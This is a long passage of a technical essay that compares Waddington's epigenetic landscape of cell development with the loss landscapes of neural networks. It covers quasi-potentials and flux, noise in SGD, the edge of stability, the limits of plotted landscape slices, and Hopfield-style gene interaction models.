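This school would require a neural network's landscape to predict outcomes from a small set of resting points. Researchers could train many copies of a network, sort them into a few kinds by what they compute, and fit a layout of attractors and saddles to the share of runs in each kind. They could then test the layout by predicting those shares for a training schedule not used in the fit. This is easy for the two-weight network, because one saddle and its ridge determine which curve any starting point leads to.

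Chen and colleagues did part of this work by cataloguing the critical points of the toy model of superposition. But they did not forecast what share of the runs would reach each shape, which would also require knowing the routes and the noise. Fontaine and colleagues suggest a resemblance to Hopfield networks, a simple model of memory in which learning also passes through saddles before it splits, but they make no forecast for a network.

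Larger networks pose two problems for the approach. The first is that Smale's theorem assumes separate resting points, whereas the minima of a network usually form continuous families. A small change sometimes breaks these up. Adding a slight penalty on large weights, ½k(a² + b²) with k between 0 and 1, reduces the two curves of minima in the two-weight network to two single points, a = b = √(1 − k) and a = b = −√(1 − k). But the same penalty would still leave a continuous family of minima for the 6-gon, because rotating it doesn't change the size of the weights. The second problem is that the slope of a language model's loss is never close to zero at its milestones, so it is unclear what the resting points would be.

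In *Dynamical systems of fate and form in development*, Plum and Serra (2025) caution that the gradient-like description of cell development may hold only near decisions, and that methods based on resting points become unreliable when signals change as fast as the cells do. They also explain why short pulses help distinguish layouts. In the early mouse embryo, pulses of FGF should become steadily less able to redirect cells if the layout is a binary choice, whereas cells should be most sensitive at some intermediate time if it is a flip. An equivalent experiment on networks would briefly change the training data at a different point in each run, then compare how often the outcome changed.

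## The view that slope explains only part of the motion

In the gradient-like models of the previous section, the height always falls. Other researchers, many of them physicists, start from the equations of a gene circuit and work out how much of the motion a slope can explain. They find that part of the motion circulates, and no height function describes that part. Network training has a similar problem even though its height, the loss, exists by construction, because the methods engineers use to train networks add movements that don't come from the slope.

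### Why gene circuits are generally not gradient systems

In *Climbing Escher's stairs*, Rodríguez-Sánchez, van Nes and Scheffer (2020) explain the difficulty by comparing it to M. C. Escher's impossible staircase, on which people walk in a closed loop while always going down. A system that repeats a cycle, such as a dividing cell, would need a landscape of this shape.

Most systems without cycles have no exact height either. Suppose two quantities x and y change at rates f(x, y) and g(x, y). If both rates are slopes of one surface V, then ∂f/∂y must equal ∂g/∂x everywhere, because both equal −∂²V/∂x∂y. This means x must respond to y exactly as strongly as y responds to x.

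Genes have no reason to meet this condition. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2010), in *The Potential Landscape of Genetic Circuits Imposes the Arrow of Time*, studied a circuit of two genes that controls several choices between cell types. The activity x₁ of the first gene changes at the rate

dx₁/dt = a x₁ⁿ/(Sⁿ + x₁ⁿ) + b Sⁿ/(Sⁿ + x₂ⁿ) − k x₁

The gene activates itself (the first term), the other gene represses it (the second), and its product breaks down (the third). The equation for the second gene is the same with 1 and 2 swapped. With the study's values of b = 1, S = 0.5 and n = 4, at the point x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the rate of change of x₁ falls by 2 per unit increase in x₂, but the rate of change of x₂ falls by only 0.22 per unit increase in x₁. These two numbers would have to be equal for the circuit to be a gradient system.

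### Slope and flux

Jin Wang, a physicist and the first author of that study, recovers a kind of height by adding noise. Write F for the velocity that the circuit gives a cell in state x, and add random kicks of constant strength D:

dx = F dt + √(2D) dW

A large population of such cells settles into a steady density P, which is high where cells spend much of their time. The flow of cells through each point is

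J = FP − D∇P

The term FP is the movement due to the circuit, and −D∇P is the tendency of noise to spread cells from crowded regions into empty ones. The density is steady if as many cells enter every region as leave it, which means ∇·J = 0. J itself can still be nonzero, because cells can keep going round. Dividing by P and writing U = −ln P gives

F = −D∇U + J/P

U is a quasi-potential that is lowest at the states cells visit most. The other term comes from the flux J. If J is zero everywhere, the system is in detailed balance, so every movement is as common as its reverse. A living cell keeps the flux going by consuming chemical energy.

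The simplest example is a plane in which every point moves towards the centre, F = −x, with D = 1. The steady density is a round bell curve, so U = ½|x|² plus a constant, and without noise each path is a straight line to the centre. Adding a rotation about the centre at ω radians per unit of time leaves P and U unchanged, because it moves cells only along circles of equal density. Without noise, the distance to the centre still shrinks as e^(−t), but the angle now grows as ωt, so every path becomes a spiral. With ω = 2π, a cell makes one full turn while its distance to the centre falls by a factor of about 2.7. The density contains no information about ω, which is a problem for anyone who infers a landscape from snapshots.

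The rotation also makes a cell's path away from the centre differ from its path back. Noise occasionally drives a cell far out, and on its most likely path outwards it turns in the same direction as on the way in. If it retraced its inward path, it would turn the other way.

The Freidlin–Wentzell quasi-potential is an alternative to U that describes the limit of very weak noise. For D = 1, it assigns each path an action, ¼∫|dx/dt − F|² dt, which measures how much noise is needed to keep a cell on that path. The height of a state is the lowest action of any path to it from an attractor. A path that follows F has zero action, so a cell without noise never climbs this surface, whereas the flux can carry a cell uphill on U. The surface also gives escape times, which grow exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues describe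 this quasi-potential as the standard choice for noisy systems. In the rotation example, both surfaces are the same bowl, but they generally differ when the noise is not weak.

Bhattacharya and colleagues define height without using noise. They follow a simulated cell along its path and lower its height at each step by its squared speed multiplied by the time taken. They then line up many of these paths to make a surface. In simulations of 1,000 noisy cells, cells switched fate less often when the ridges were higher, which supported the result. Still, the same circuit can have three different landscapes, depending on the definition of height.

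### Development and its reversal

For some strengths of self-activation, the two-gene circuit has three attractors. The central one represents an undecided cell, in which both genes are active at similar levels. The two outer ones represent fates, in each of which a single gene dominates. Wang and colleagues found that the barriers on U are unequal, so noise moves a cell out of the central valley more easily than back into it.

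In 2011, Wang, Zhang and colleagues computed the most likely paths between such states. The paths did not follow the steepest descent on U, and the path from the undecided state to a fate was not the reverse of the path back. Li and Wang (2013), in *Quantifying Cell Fate Decisions for Differentiation and Reprogramming*, found the same difference between forward and return paths in a model of 52 genes from human stem cells. On this account, a specialised cell turning back into a stem cell does not retrace the path of development, and its route cannot be read from the positions of the valleys. These paths are predictions from equations whose form and constants the modellers chose, so they depend on the modelled gene circuit being right.

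Casey Barkan and Tom Chou object to the split itself. In *Incorporating stochastic gene expression, signaling-mediated intercellular interactions, and regulated cell proliferation*, they point out that a valley of the slope part may contain no attractor of the full system. The formula U = −ln P also gives the true landscape only if the noise has constant strength and there is no circulation. The strength of the noise in gene activity usually varies with the activity. A change of coordinates can make the noise constant or remove the circulation, but not both. Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues found a mild mismatch between valley and attractor in a test system with four wells. When they added a circulating interaction near one resting point, that point ended up slightly outside its computed well.

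Even so, several recent models fit slope and rotation together. In *Chreode*, Qiu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 2.4 million cells from mouse embryos to predict a cell's later state. The network adds together a movement down a learned slope, a rotation and a random spread. Feeding what it had learned into an existing predictor of how cells respond to genetic changes reduced that predictor's error by 12.4%. This suggests the network captured something general about cells, but the improvement doesn't measure flux. The learned slope and rotation both vary with the cell's state, so the network could assign some movements to either.

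In *Generative epigenetic landscapes map the topology and topography of cell fates*, Mochulska and Francois build landscapes from local patches of slope and rotation and use simulated evolution to search for combinations that fit. They apply the method to the formation of body segments, which in many animals involves genes that switch on and off in cycles. Slope alone could not produce these cycles. The search yields a collection of landscapes for one problem, including new layouts.

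### Noise that makes its own valleys

Uneven noise can distort a landscape even without circulation. For example, suppose a flat strip has a wall at each end, and D is twice as large in the left half as in the right. If the size of each random step depends on where the step starts, cells spend only a third of their time in the left half. U then has a valley on the right, although nothing pushes cells towards it.

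Fassoni (2026), in *Stochastic gradient descent on the epigenetic landscape*, builds this effect into a theory of cancer. Each cell drifts down a fixed potential while subject to noise, which may be stronger in some states than in others. A tumour's cells could therefore switch type more readily because they are noisier, even if the potential is unchanged, and a snapshot of the cells could not show whether the noise or the potential had changed. Fassoni's model places the states along a line, so the cells cannot circulate.

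Cell division could also distort the picture, since fast-dividing types become common wherever they sit in the landscape. Fassoni proves that if all types compete equally for the same limited resources, this effect fades and the long-run mix of types depends only on the rates of switching between them. The theorem assumes that cells can get from any state to any other, at least indirectly, which is not true of strictly one-way development.

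Fassoni describes the cells as performing SGD "in the Langevin sense", which means only that they follow a slope with random noise added, since a cell has no training examples. But SGD in a network does have uneven noise, so the effect applies there too.

### The noise in SGD

A step of plain SGD follows the steepest downhill direction of the loss only on average, and the size and direction of its error vary with the current weights. If η is the learning rate, each step counts as time η, and C is the covariance of the single-example gradients, a batch of B examples gives noise of strength D = ηC/(2B). Larger learning rates and smaller batches therefore make training noisier.

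The two-weight network shows how much this can matter. If c = 1 and every training target is exact, each example's slope is zero wherever ab = 1. The noise vanishes there, and the network stops. Now let the inputs be +1 or −1, add a random error of +0.5 or −0.5 to each target, and train on one example at a time. A step changes a by an amount proportional to b and changes b by an amount proportional to a, with the result that

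new (a² − b²) = old (a² − b²) × (1 − η²r²)

where r is the network's error on that example. Because of the errors in the targets, r does not settle at zero. The difference between a² and b² therefore keeps shrinking, and the network drifts along the curve of minima towards a = b = 1. From (2, ½) with η = 0.1, the difference halves in a little over 200 steps. The average loss is the same all along the curve, so its slope can't explain the drift.

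To find out when SGD circulates, treat the loss near a minimum as a bowl, ½wᵀHw, where w is the displacement from the minimum and H is the matrix of curvatures. Treat C as constant. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) uses this approximation, under which the weights settle into a bell-shaped cloud with a covariance Σ that satisfies

HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)C

The flux is zero only if the slope and the noise balance at every point, which requires HΣ = (η/2B)C. C is a covariance matrix and therefore symmetric, so HΣ must be symmetric too, which means HΣ = ΣH. Since C is a multiple of HΣ, it also commutes with H. Conversely, if HC = CH, then Σ = (η/2B)H⁻¹C satisfies both equations. SGD near a minimum therefore has no circulation exactly when H and C commute, which means that the noise and the bowl share a set of principal axes.

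For example, suppose the loss is three times as steep along one weight as along the other, and the noise tends to raise or lower both weights together. After each push, the weight in the steeper direction returns first. Over many pushes, the network tends to circle the minimum in one direction, even though the loss is a simple bowl.

Stronger noise in some directions is not enough to produce this effect. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) derives that, without a penalty on large weights, C is proportional to H near a minimum. The two matrices then commute, so the flux is zero, but the quasi-potential still differs from the loss. *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (2020) works out the case C = H, where the steep directions receive just enough extra noise to make the cloud round. The weights behave as if in a round bowl, even if the loss is a long, narrow valley. A penalty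 on large weights adds a noise component that need not line up with the curvature.

### Evidence from trained networks

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) brought these ideas to deep learning in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*. They defined a potential from the steady density of the weights, much as Wang had for genes, and showed that it equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. In their image classifiers, nearly all the noise was in just 0.3% to 2% of the possible directions.

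Chaudhari and Soatto also argued that SGD's most likely paths are closed loops. Their argument assumes that the non-slope part of the motion has zero divergence, which they borrowed from thermodynamics and did not derive for networks. To look for loops, they trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The weights' motion contained slow rhythms, and their values stayed correlated over very long times, which rules out simple random jitter around a minimum. But a slow drift along a flat direction, like the one in the two-weight network, could produce similar signals, so the loops are less certain than the unequal noise.

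In 2021, Yu Feng and Yuhai Tu found another sign that SGD is not a system at thermal equilibrium. At equilibrium, a particle wanders furthest in the flattest directions of a landscape. In the trained networks Feng and Tu measured, the weights instead varied most in the steepest directions, because the noise was much stronger there. This is direct evidence that the loss is a poor guide to where SGD spends its time. It doesn't by itself show circulation, because noise that is stronger in steep directions can still line up with the bowl's axes.

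Later work treats the departure from equilibrium as normal. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes late training as a steady state in which probability can keep flowing after the loss has levelled off. It recommends measuring the departure by the rate of entropy production, which is zero only under detailed balance.

Jin Wang has also applied the idea of flux to neural networks. In *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, Liu and Wang (2025) trained small networks to classify handwritten digits. They attribute a late transition, in which training converges, to flux through weight space. Whether the transition happens depends on the training settings. They also found that the losses of different examples became more alike as the network learned to fit them all, which weakens the noise. The network's loops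 through weight space would therefore shrink as its fit improved, so flux should matter most when some error remains.

### What a finite step adds

Gradient descent departs from the slope of the loss even if it uses every example at every step, because each step is a straight line of finite length, while the path of steepest descent usually curves. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) treat this mismatch as a form of irreversibility in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*. In the two-weight network, a step from a = b = 0.5 with η = 0.1, followed by a step back up the slope, leaves both weights at about 0.4993 instead of 0.5.

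For small η, finite steps follow the slope of a slightly different surface:

L + (η/4)|∇L|²

This surface is higher than the loss wherever the loss is steep, so training tends toward regions where the slope is gentler. Because the surface is still a height function, finite steps alone do not cause circulation at this level of accuracy. For SGD, the extra term uses the squared slope of the loss on each example, averaged over the examples. This average explains the drift in the two-weight network with faulty targets, because along the curve ab = 1 it is proportional to a² + b², which is lowest at a = b = 1.

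Ziyin and colleagues tested whether a higher learning rate can make a network's updates fluctuate less. They trained a small transformer to reverse sequences of 16 tokens and, after 1,000 steps, raised or lowered the learning rate by a factor of five. The higher rate made the transformer's updates fluctuate less, whereas in a simple linear model it made them fluctuate more, as expected. Their explanation is that a large network has many minima and flat directions, so it can move to a place where the slopes vary less, while the linear model must stay at its only minimum.

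### The edge of stability

The corrected surface no longer predicts the motion well when steps are too long for the curvature. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh in a direction with curvature h. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the network farther from it.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks typically operates close to this limit, which they called the edge of stability. The largest curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. The loss keeps falling over longer periods but sometimes rises from one step to the next, unlike the height of a ball that only rolls downhill.

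The two-weight network behaves similarly near a steep part of its curve of minima. The curvature across the curve is a² + b², so with η = 0.5 a minimum is stable only if a² + b² is less than 4. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0.55, with exact targets, the network jumps back and forth across the curve, and the loss climbs unevenly from 0.005 to about 0.020 over 11 steps. Meanwhile, the jumps carry the network towards a flatter part of the curve, where it settles at about (1.86, 0.54). With very small steps, it would have settled at about (1.99, 0.50) without the loss rising.

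In this example, the learning rate determines which minima are attractors. The loss is zero at (2, ½), but with η = 0.5 the network moves away from that point after almost any disturbance. A drawing of the loss landscape would show a valley floor there without indicating that the ball can't rest on it.

### Momentum and competing networks

Many training methods also use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The state of training then includes the velocity as well as the weights. On a bowl-shaped loss with one weight, the weight and velocity together spiral towards rest, so even this simple system combines slope with rotation. The loss can rise as they do. With very small steps, the sum of the loss and a term for the speed never rises, much as friction drains the energy of a real ball. This sum can therefore serve as the height of a landscape in place of the loss, but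 training does not move straight down it.

No such repair works for some forms of training with two players. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network makes images while another learns to tell them from real photographs, and each improves at the other's expense. The simplest version has one weight for each player. The first player changes x to lower the product xy, and the second changes y to raise it:

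dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x

The motion is pure rotation, with the players circling the point (0, 0) at a constant distance. No height can decrease all the way around a closed loop, and Smale's theorem does not cover such cycles. Each player has its own loss, but the surface of that loss changes whenever the other player moves.

If both players move at once in steps of finite length, they spiral outwards from the circle, because each step multiplies their squared distance from the centre by 1 + η². At η = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 140 steps. Adding a penalty of ½kx² for the first player and ½ky² for the second pulls both weights towards zero, and with small enough steps the players spiral in to the centre.

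## The view that the picture misleads

Rand's school and Wang's both keep a surface and add something to it, such as a metric or a flux. Other biologists and some philosophers doubt that a surface is the right place to start. They object mostly to Waddington's drawing, which is so easy to understand that people read things into it that nobody has shown to be true of cells.

### From an aid to thought to a standard illustration

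Waddington wanted a picture that embryologists and geneticists could share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Biological Development* cites Scott Gilbert's 1991 argument that the branching tracks unify genetics and embryology, because cells, genes and whole organisms can all be drawn in the same form.

In 1961, François Jacob and Jacques Monod used a model called the operon to explain how bacteria switch genes on and off, and many biologists came to think of development as a program written in DNA. Waddington's landscape had little to offer them. Squier (2017), in *Epigenetic Landscapes*, dates its fall from use as a scientific model to the late 1960s and its return to the start of this century, when genomics began to produce very large datasets. Baedke (2013), in *The epigenetic landscape in the course of time*, gives a slightly different account, in which Waddington's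 work never really caught on in mainstream biology but his pictures spread widely elsewhere, even to developmental psychology and cultural anthropology. The two accounts are compatible if the landscape fell out of use mainly in laboratory biology.

A few theorists meanwhile developed the idea that a cell type is an attractor. In 1969, Stuart Kauffman simulated randomly wired networks of genes that were either on or off. The networks settled into repeating cycles, which Kauffman identified with cell types. In 2005, Sui Huang and colleagues found experimental support for the idea when they used either of two chemicals to turn human leukaemia cells called HL60 into neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. Gene activity took quite different routes under the two treatments but reached the same pattern, as it would if that pattern were an attractor. Nicol-Benoit, le Goff and Michel (2013) stress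 this convergence in *Drawing a Waddington landscape to capture dynamic epigenetics*.

In 2006, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka added four genes to ordinary mouse cells and turned them back into something like embryonic stem cells. Waddington's slope became the usual way to illustrate such reprogramming, with the ball travelling back uphill, which is odd because nothing in the drawing can move a ball uphill.

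By then people could use the picture without a theory behind it. Fusco and colleagues mention a 2011 commentary that used a landscape to present another team's stem cell experiment, although that team's paper never mentioned landscapes. Nerlich (2019), in *From epigenetic landscapes to epigenetic pancakes*, observes that the ball on the hill became a "meme", while most people forgot the river and the ropes underneath. In one later version, a cloud with a human face blows on the ball to represent nutrition. An artist could probably add almost any biological influence in this way, which is a reason to doubt that the picture fits as well as it seems to.

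### A metaphor treated as a model

In 2011, Wang and colleagues wrote that the landscape "is no longer a metaphor" because they could calculate it. Fusco and colleagues propose testing such claims by asking whether we can learn about a thing by studying its representation on its own, as with a model, or can only amend the representation as we learn about the thing by other means, as with a metaphor. They regard this as a matter of degree and place landscape pictures of development nearer to metaphor.

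The test is useful because it separates the drawing from the mathematics. Measuring every valley in Waddington's 1957 figure would teach us nothing new about embryos. Sáez and colleagues, by contrast, fitted a landscape to stem cells and used its equations to predict the results of new experiments, and several of those predictions proved correct. A network's loss also passes the test, because we can calculate its slopes and critical points.

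Fusco and colleagues also compare Waddington with the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 drew evolution as the movement of populations over hills whose height represents fitness. Wright based his picture on a mathematical model he already had, and naturalists then used the picture without the mathematics. Waddington had only experimental observations, and others added the mathematics decades later. The drawing therefore doesn't make the modern equations any more credible, and they often contradict it. On the surface that Wang and colleagues calculated, for example, a stem cell can rest in a hollow, and paths can begin to divide while the cell is still there. Fusco and colleagues call such surfaces "quasi-landscapes", because readers have to suppress the expectation that a ball will simply roll down them.

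Loss landscapes are closer to Wright's fitness landscape, because in both the function came before the picture. Wright's picture could still mislead, as theorists later showed that fitness surfaces with many dimensions have properties that no three-dimensional drawing can capture.

Vittadello, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a mathematical framework for modelling cell fate dynamics*, recommend random dynamical systems rather than the surface as a foundation. These systems specify how a cell's state changes under chance and changing conditions, without assuming any height. But the framework is so general that adopting it rules out very little about how a cell behaves. It covers ordinary and stochastic differential equations as well as models that move in discrete steps.

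### Dimensions, height and neighbours

Nicol-Benoit and colleagues show how quickly the drawing runs out of room. They begin with one gene whose product stimulates its own production. The landscape is then a curve, and its height is minus the running total of the gene's rate of change:

V(x) = −∫ f(x) dx

With a single gene, a height function always exists, because there is only one path between any two states. With two genes, it may not exist, but if it does, we can draw it as a surface. With three, the genes take up all three dimensions, leaving none for height. Nicol-Benoit and colleagues conclude that Waddington's view from below, where many genes pull on a two-dimensional surface, "does not make sense" as a literal diagram. They still consider landscapes essential for understanding gene networks, though not realistic as modelling tools.

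Rand's school would answer that a decision may need only two dimensions even if thousands of genes take part. That may be right near a bifurcation, but Vittadello and colleagues object to assuming it from the outset, because an analysis that starts by reducing the data to a few dimensions can't show that more were needed.

Height in the landscape has too many meanings. Waddington tilted the surface so that later states are lower, which makes height a measure of time. Height also represents potency, the range of fates still open to a cell, and other biologists have since read it as free energy. These quantities need not change together. A stem cell can keep the same potency for years, but Waddington's slope has nowhere for it to stop.

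Height in a loss landscape means only loss, but readers can easily give it the meanings it has in Waddington's picture too. In the two-weight network with c = 1, the point (3, 3) has a loss of 32, compared with ½ at the saddle. With small steps, a network that starts at (3, 3) or nearby can reach only the positive curve, even though the point's height suggests that every outcome is still possible. The points where the outcome is undecided lie along the ridge a + b = 0, and some of them have a much lower loss. Loss is also a poor measure of how long training has run, because SGD can drift for a long time along a curve of equal loss.

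Cells also influence one another, but Waddington's picture shows only a single ball. Vittadello and colleagues point out that the usual picture gives every cell the same landscape and leaves out the signals that cells exchange. Corson and Siggia dealt with this by letting each cell's landscape depend on where its neighbours were, but only for a small group of cells. *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions*, which supports the approach, lists signalling between cells among the problems still to be solved. The objection has less force for neural networks, because a network that trains alone on fixed data does behave like a single ball. It still applies to networks that train against each other.

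Anderson, Verd and Jaeger, in *Drawing to Extend Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape*, also object on practical grounds that it is unclear how the ball's position corresponds to anything a laboratory can measure. Anderson, an artist, worked with the two scientists on alternatives. For the oscillating genes that help form body segments, they wound the path around a torus, a surface shaped like a ring doughnut, so it could keep returning to the same side. They later tried a Klein bottle, which could combine cycles with branches. Unlike Waddington's landscape, these surfaces don't require every process to run downhill, though they are less memorable.

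### Looking for attractors in single-cell data

If cell types are attractors in the space of gene activity, measurements of many cells should show a dense cloud around each attractor, where noise has scattered the cells of that type, and fewer cells between the clouds. Sparta, Hamilton and colleagues (2023), in *A lack of distinct cell identities in single-cell measurements*, looked for such clouds in data from various tissues and organisms, collected with several single-cell technologies.

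They used graph theory, the mathematics of points and links. A graph can link cells with similar measurements, so researchers can study how crowded each region is without first sorting the cells into types. Avoiding that step matters because the usual clustering programs return groups even when the data have no natural gaps.

Sparta and colleagues found that different cell types occupied the same regions. Cell density was very uneven, but not in the way expected near an attractor. Measurement noise, differences in scale between genes and the choice of genes did not explain this. None of the standard transformations of the data recovered the missing structure.

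Varying the choice of genes is an important check, because irrelevant measurements can hide real clusters. Suppose two cell types differ by 10 units along one direction, and the activity of each of 1,000 genes varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The types are completely separate along that direction. But if we measure distance using all the genes, two cells of the same type are typically 44.7 units apart and two cells of different types 45.8, so a graph built on those distances would mix the types together. Sparta and colleagues got the same answer with different sets of genes, which makes it less likely that irrelevant genes hid real clusters, although a set that nobody tried could still separate the types.

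Another possible reply is that cell types may differ in ways that gene activity doesn't show. Vittadello and colleagues, who were not writing about this result, argue that a cell's state also includes its proteins and their chemical modifications, its metabolites and the physical arrangement of its DNA. They suspect that biologists concentrate on RNA partly because it has become easy to measure. Two types that overlap in RNA might therefore be far apart in a fuller description. But Sparta and colleagues did not rely on a single technology, and a defender who keeps appealing to unmeasured properties makes the attractor theory impossible to refute.

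The HL60 experiment supports the opposite view, since the cells did converge in gene activity. However, it followed one cell line under two treatments, and convergence of the average pattern doesn't show how individual cells are spread around it. The result of Sparta and colleagues probably counts most against treating every cluster in a dataset as a valley. It is weaker evidence against attractors themselves.

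The two-weight network is an example of how coordinates can mislead. Its minima form a curve with no dense centre in weight space, but they all compute the same function, so the whole curve is a single point in function space.

### Pictures of loss landscapes

Researchers cannot draw a surface with a million horizontal directions, so they draw slices. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow, Oriol Vinyals and Andrew Saxe measured the loss along the straight line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights. The loss usually fell smoothly, and they suggested that training seldom meets serious obstacles. But SGD doesn't follow that line, so a smooth slice is weak evidence about the loss along the path SGD takes.

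Hao Li and colleagues produced the best-known pictures of loss landscapes in 2018. They chose two random directions from a trained network and plotted the loss over the plane those directions define. Very deep networks had jagged surfaces, but adding skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers, made the surfaces smooth.

Li and colleagues knew that the scale of the weights can distort such plots. In the two-weight network, (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) compute the same function, but the valley is about 50 times more sharply curved at the first point. Their remedy was to make each step proportional to the size of the weights it changes. If we replace a by a(1 + u) and b by b(1 + v), the loss at any point on the curve of minima becomes

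L = ½(1 − (1 + u)(1 + v))²

and the false difference disappears.

Rescaling can't restore the directions that a slice leaves out. Even in the two-weight network, a slice along a = −b shows a minimum at the origin, which is actually a saddle. With more weights, such mistakes become hard to avoid. In a network with a million weights, for example, the loss at a critical point might curve steeply down in ten directions (curvature −100) and gently up in all the others (curvature 0.01). A random direction is a mixture of all of them, and its average curvature is about +0.009. Almost every random slice would therefore look like the bottom of a bowl, even though the loss falls steeply in ten directions. Li and colleagues also recognized this problem, and checked the curvature separately where their plots looked like bowls.

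The problem remains in current models. In 2025, Huanran Chen and colleagues reported that large language models sit in broad basins when their weights are moved in random directions, and that these basins widen as models grow. But the loss rose sharply along the worst directions, which a plot made from random directions would not show.

A slice can also show features that the full landscape lacks. The points (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) lie on the same curve of minima, and a network can move along it from one to the other without changing its loss. On the straight line between them, the loss rises to about 6.2, so a slice along that line shows two valleys separated by a high ridge.

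Pictures of the path have a similar weakness. Researchers often plot a run in the two directions that account for most of its movement. Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein showed in 2018 that a random walk in a space of very many dimensions becomes a smooth parabola when plotted this way, and that the two directions account for about 76% of its variance. A smooth curve on such a plot is therefore not evidence of a valley, because a random walk on flat ground produces one too.

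The surface in these pictures is usually the loss averaged over many examples, and no single step of SGD follows it. In the two-weight network with faulty targets, half the examples have their minima where ab = 1.5 and the other half where ab = 0.5, so only the average loss has a valley at ab = 1. When the network is trained on one example at a time, each step pulls the weights toward ab = 1.5 or ab = 0.5 instead of following the slope of that valley.

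### Judging the picture by its predictions

Defenders accept much of this criticism. The Briscoe Lab, in *The Dynamics of Cell Fate Specification In The Single Cell Era* (2024), agrees that the landscape has become a cliché, and blames people who treat it as a fixed map. Waddington included ropes to move the surface, and the signals a cell receives can be thought of as adjusting them. The picture therefore need not be static, though this does not answer Ferrell's objection to its branch points.

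Their stronger argument is that every model leaves things out, so we should judge a simplified landscape by its predictions. The fitted landscapes for stem cells and the neural tube predicted the outcome of some new experiments. Critics can fairly respond that those predictions came from the equations, and that the drawing only helped people understand them. Fusco and colleagues, following Fagan, take roughly this view. But a drawing that helps researchers find a good set of equations is useful, even if they then have to ignore much of what it suggests.

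Plots of loss do worse by the same standard, because they seldom predict anything definite. One natural prediction is that training is more successful when the loss changes more smoothly along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained weights. Tiffany Vlaar and Jonathan Frankle tested this in 2022 by varying the data, the starting weights and the training method. They found that the shape of the loss curve along this line was not a reliable guide to the network's accuracy on new examples. The faults of two-dimensional plots do not affect the free energy calculation for the 5-gon and 6-gon or the LLC estimates, since neither depended on such a plot.

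## What shapes the surface: genes, data and architecture

Waddington drew ropes beneath the surface to explain where the valleys come from. In the 1957 drawing, many of the ropes join on their way up from the pegs, so several genes pull on the same spot. If one gene changes, the tension shifts throughout the tangle. Waddington concluded that the effect of a mutation depends on all the other genes as well as on the one that mutated.

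Modern biologists describe gene regulation in similar terms. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue that DNA determines how readily certain molecules bind to one another, and that these affinities together shape a landscape that guides development. They reject the idea that DNA is a blueprint in which each part matches a part of the body. In *Decoding cell fate*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a disturbance can change a cell's fate. It can move the cell from one attractor to another, or it can reshape the landscape by raising, lowering or creating attractors.

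### A landscape made from gene interactions

The Hopfield network, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982 as a model of memory, shows how interactions can generate a surface. Applied to cells, it treats each gene as on (xᵢ = 1) or off (xᵢ = −1), and a number Jᵢⱼ gives the strength of the interaction between genes i and j. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, give the height of a state as

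E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

Genes switch one at a time, and only when switching lowers E. To make a chosen pattern of activity a resting point, a modeller gives each pair of genes a positive J if they are in the same state in that pattern and a negative J if they are in different states.

In an example with three genes and the pattern on, on, off, every J is ⅓ or −⅓. The height is −1 at this pattern and at its mirror image (off, off, on), and ⅓ at the other six states. Switching the first gene off raises the height by 4/3 if the second gene is on and the third is off, lowers it by 4/3 if the second is off and the third is on, and leaves it unchanged if those two genes match. The effect of one gene therefore depends on the others, as in Waddington's drawing.

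Taherian Fard, Srihari and colleagues (2016), in *Not just a colourful metaphor*, built landscapes of this kind from measurements of 12 biological processes. They set each J to the correlation between two genes' activity across all the samples. As HES2 human embryonic stem cells differentiated, the height rose from −1.32 million at the start to −0.60 million at an intermediate stage, then fell to −3.31 million in the differentiated cells. The height rose and then fell in all 12 datasets, whereas Waddington's surface slopes down all the way.

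Part of the arc may come from the method. If gene activity drifted from one pattern to its opposite, the samples at both ends would fit the correlations well and those in the middle would not. The ends would be low even without attractors. A correlation also has no direction, so any two genes in the model affect each other equally, but real gene circuits generally don't work this way.

When a Hopfield network stores several patterns, each adds its own term to J and therefore to the height. The resting points don't add up in the same way. Yampolskaya and Mehta explain that a network storing three patterns often has extra resting points that are mixtures of the three. Neural network training similarly combines simple heights with complicated resting points.

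### Each example pulls separately

The loss of a network is a weighted average over its training examples:

L(w) = Σ pᵢ ℓᵢ(w)

Here w is all the network's weights, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and pᵢ is the importance given to that example. Increasing pᵢ by ε adds εℓᵢ(w) to the height at every point w, whatever the other examples are. If the examples are the pegs of this landscape, each peg's rope runs straight to the surface without joining the others.

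The position of a minimum depends on the examples in a more complicated way. The slope of L is zero at the old minimum, and the slope of L + εℓᵢ must be zero at the new one. If δ is the distance between them and H is the matrix of curvatures, this means that, for small ε,

Hδ + ε∇ℓᵢ = 0, so δ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

Giving example i more weight moves the minimum by −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ per unit of added weight, where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example and H is the Hessian of the total loss. Because H is a sum over all the examples, the effect of one example on the minimum depends on all the others, much as the joined ropes under Waddington's landscape make the effect of one gene depend on other genes.

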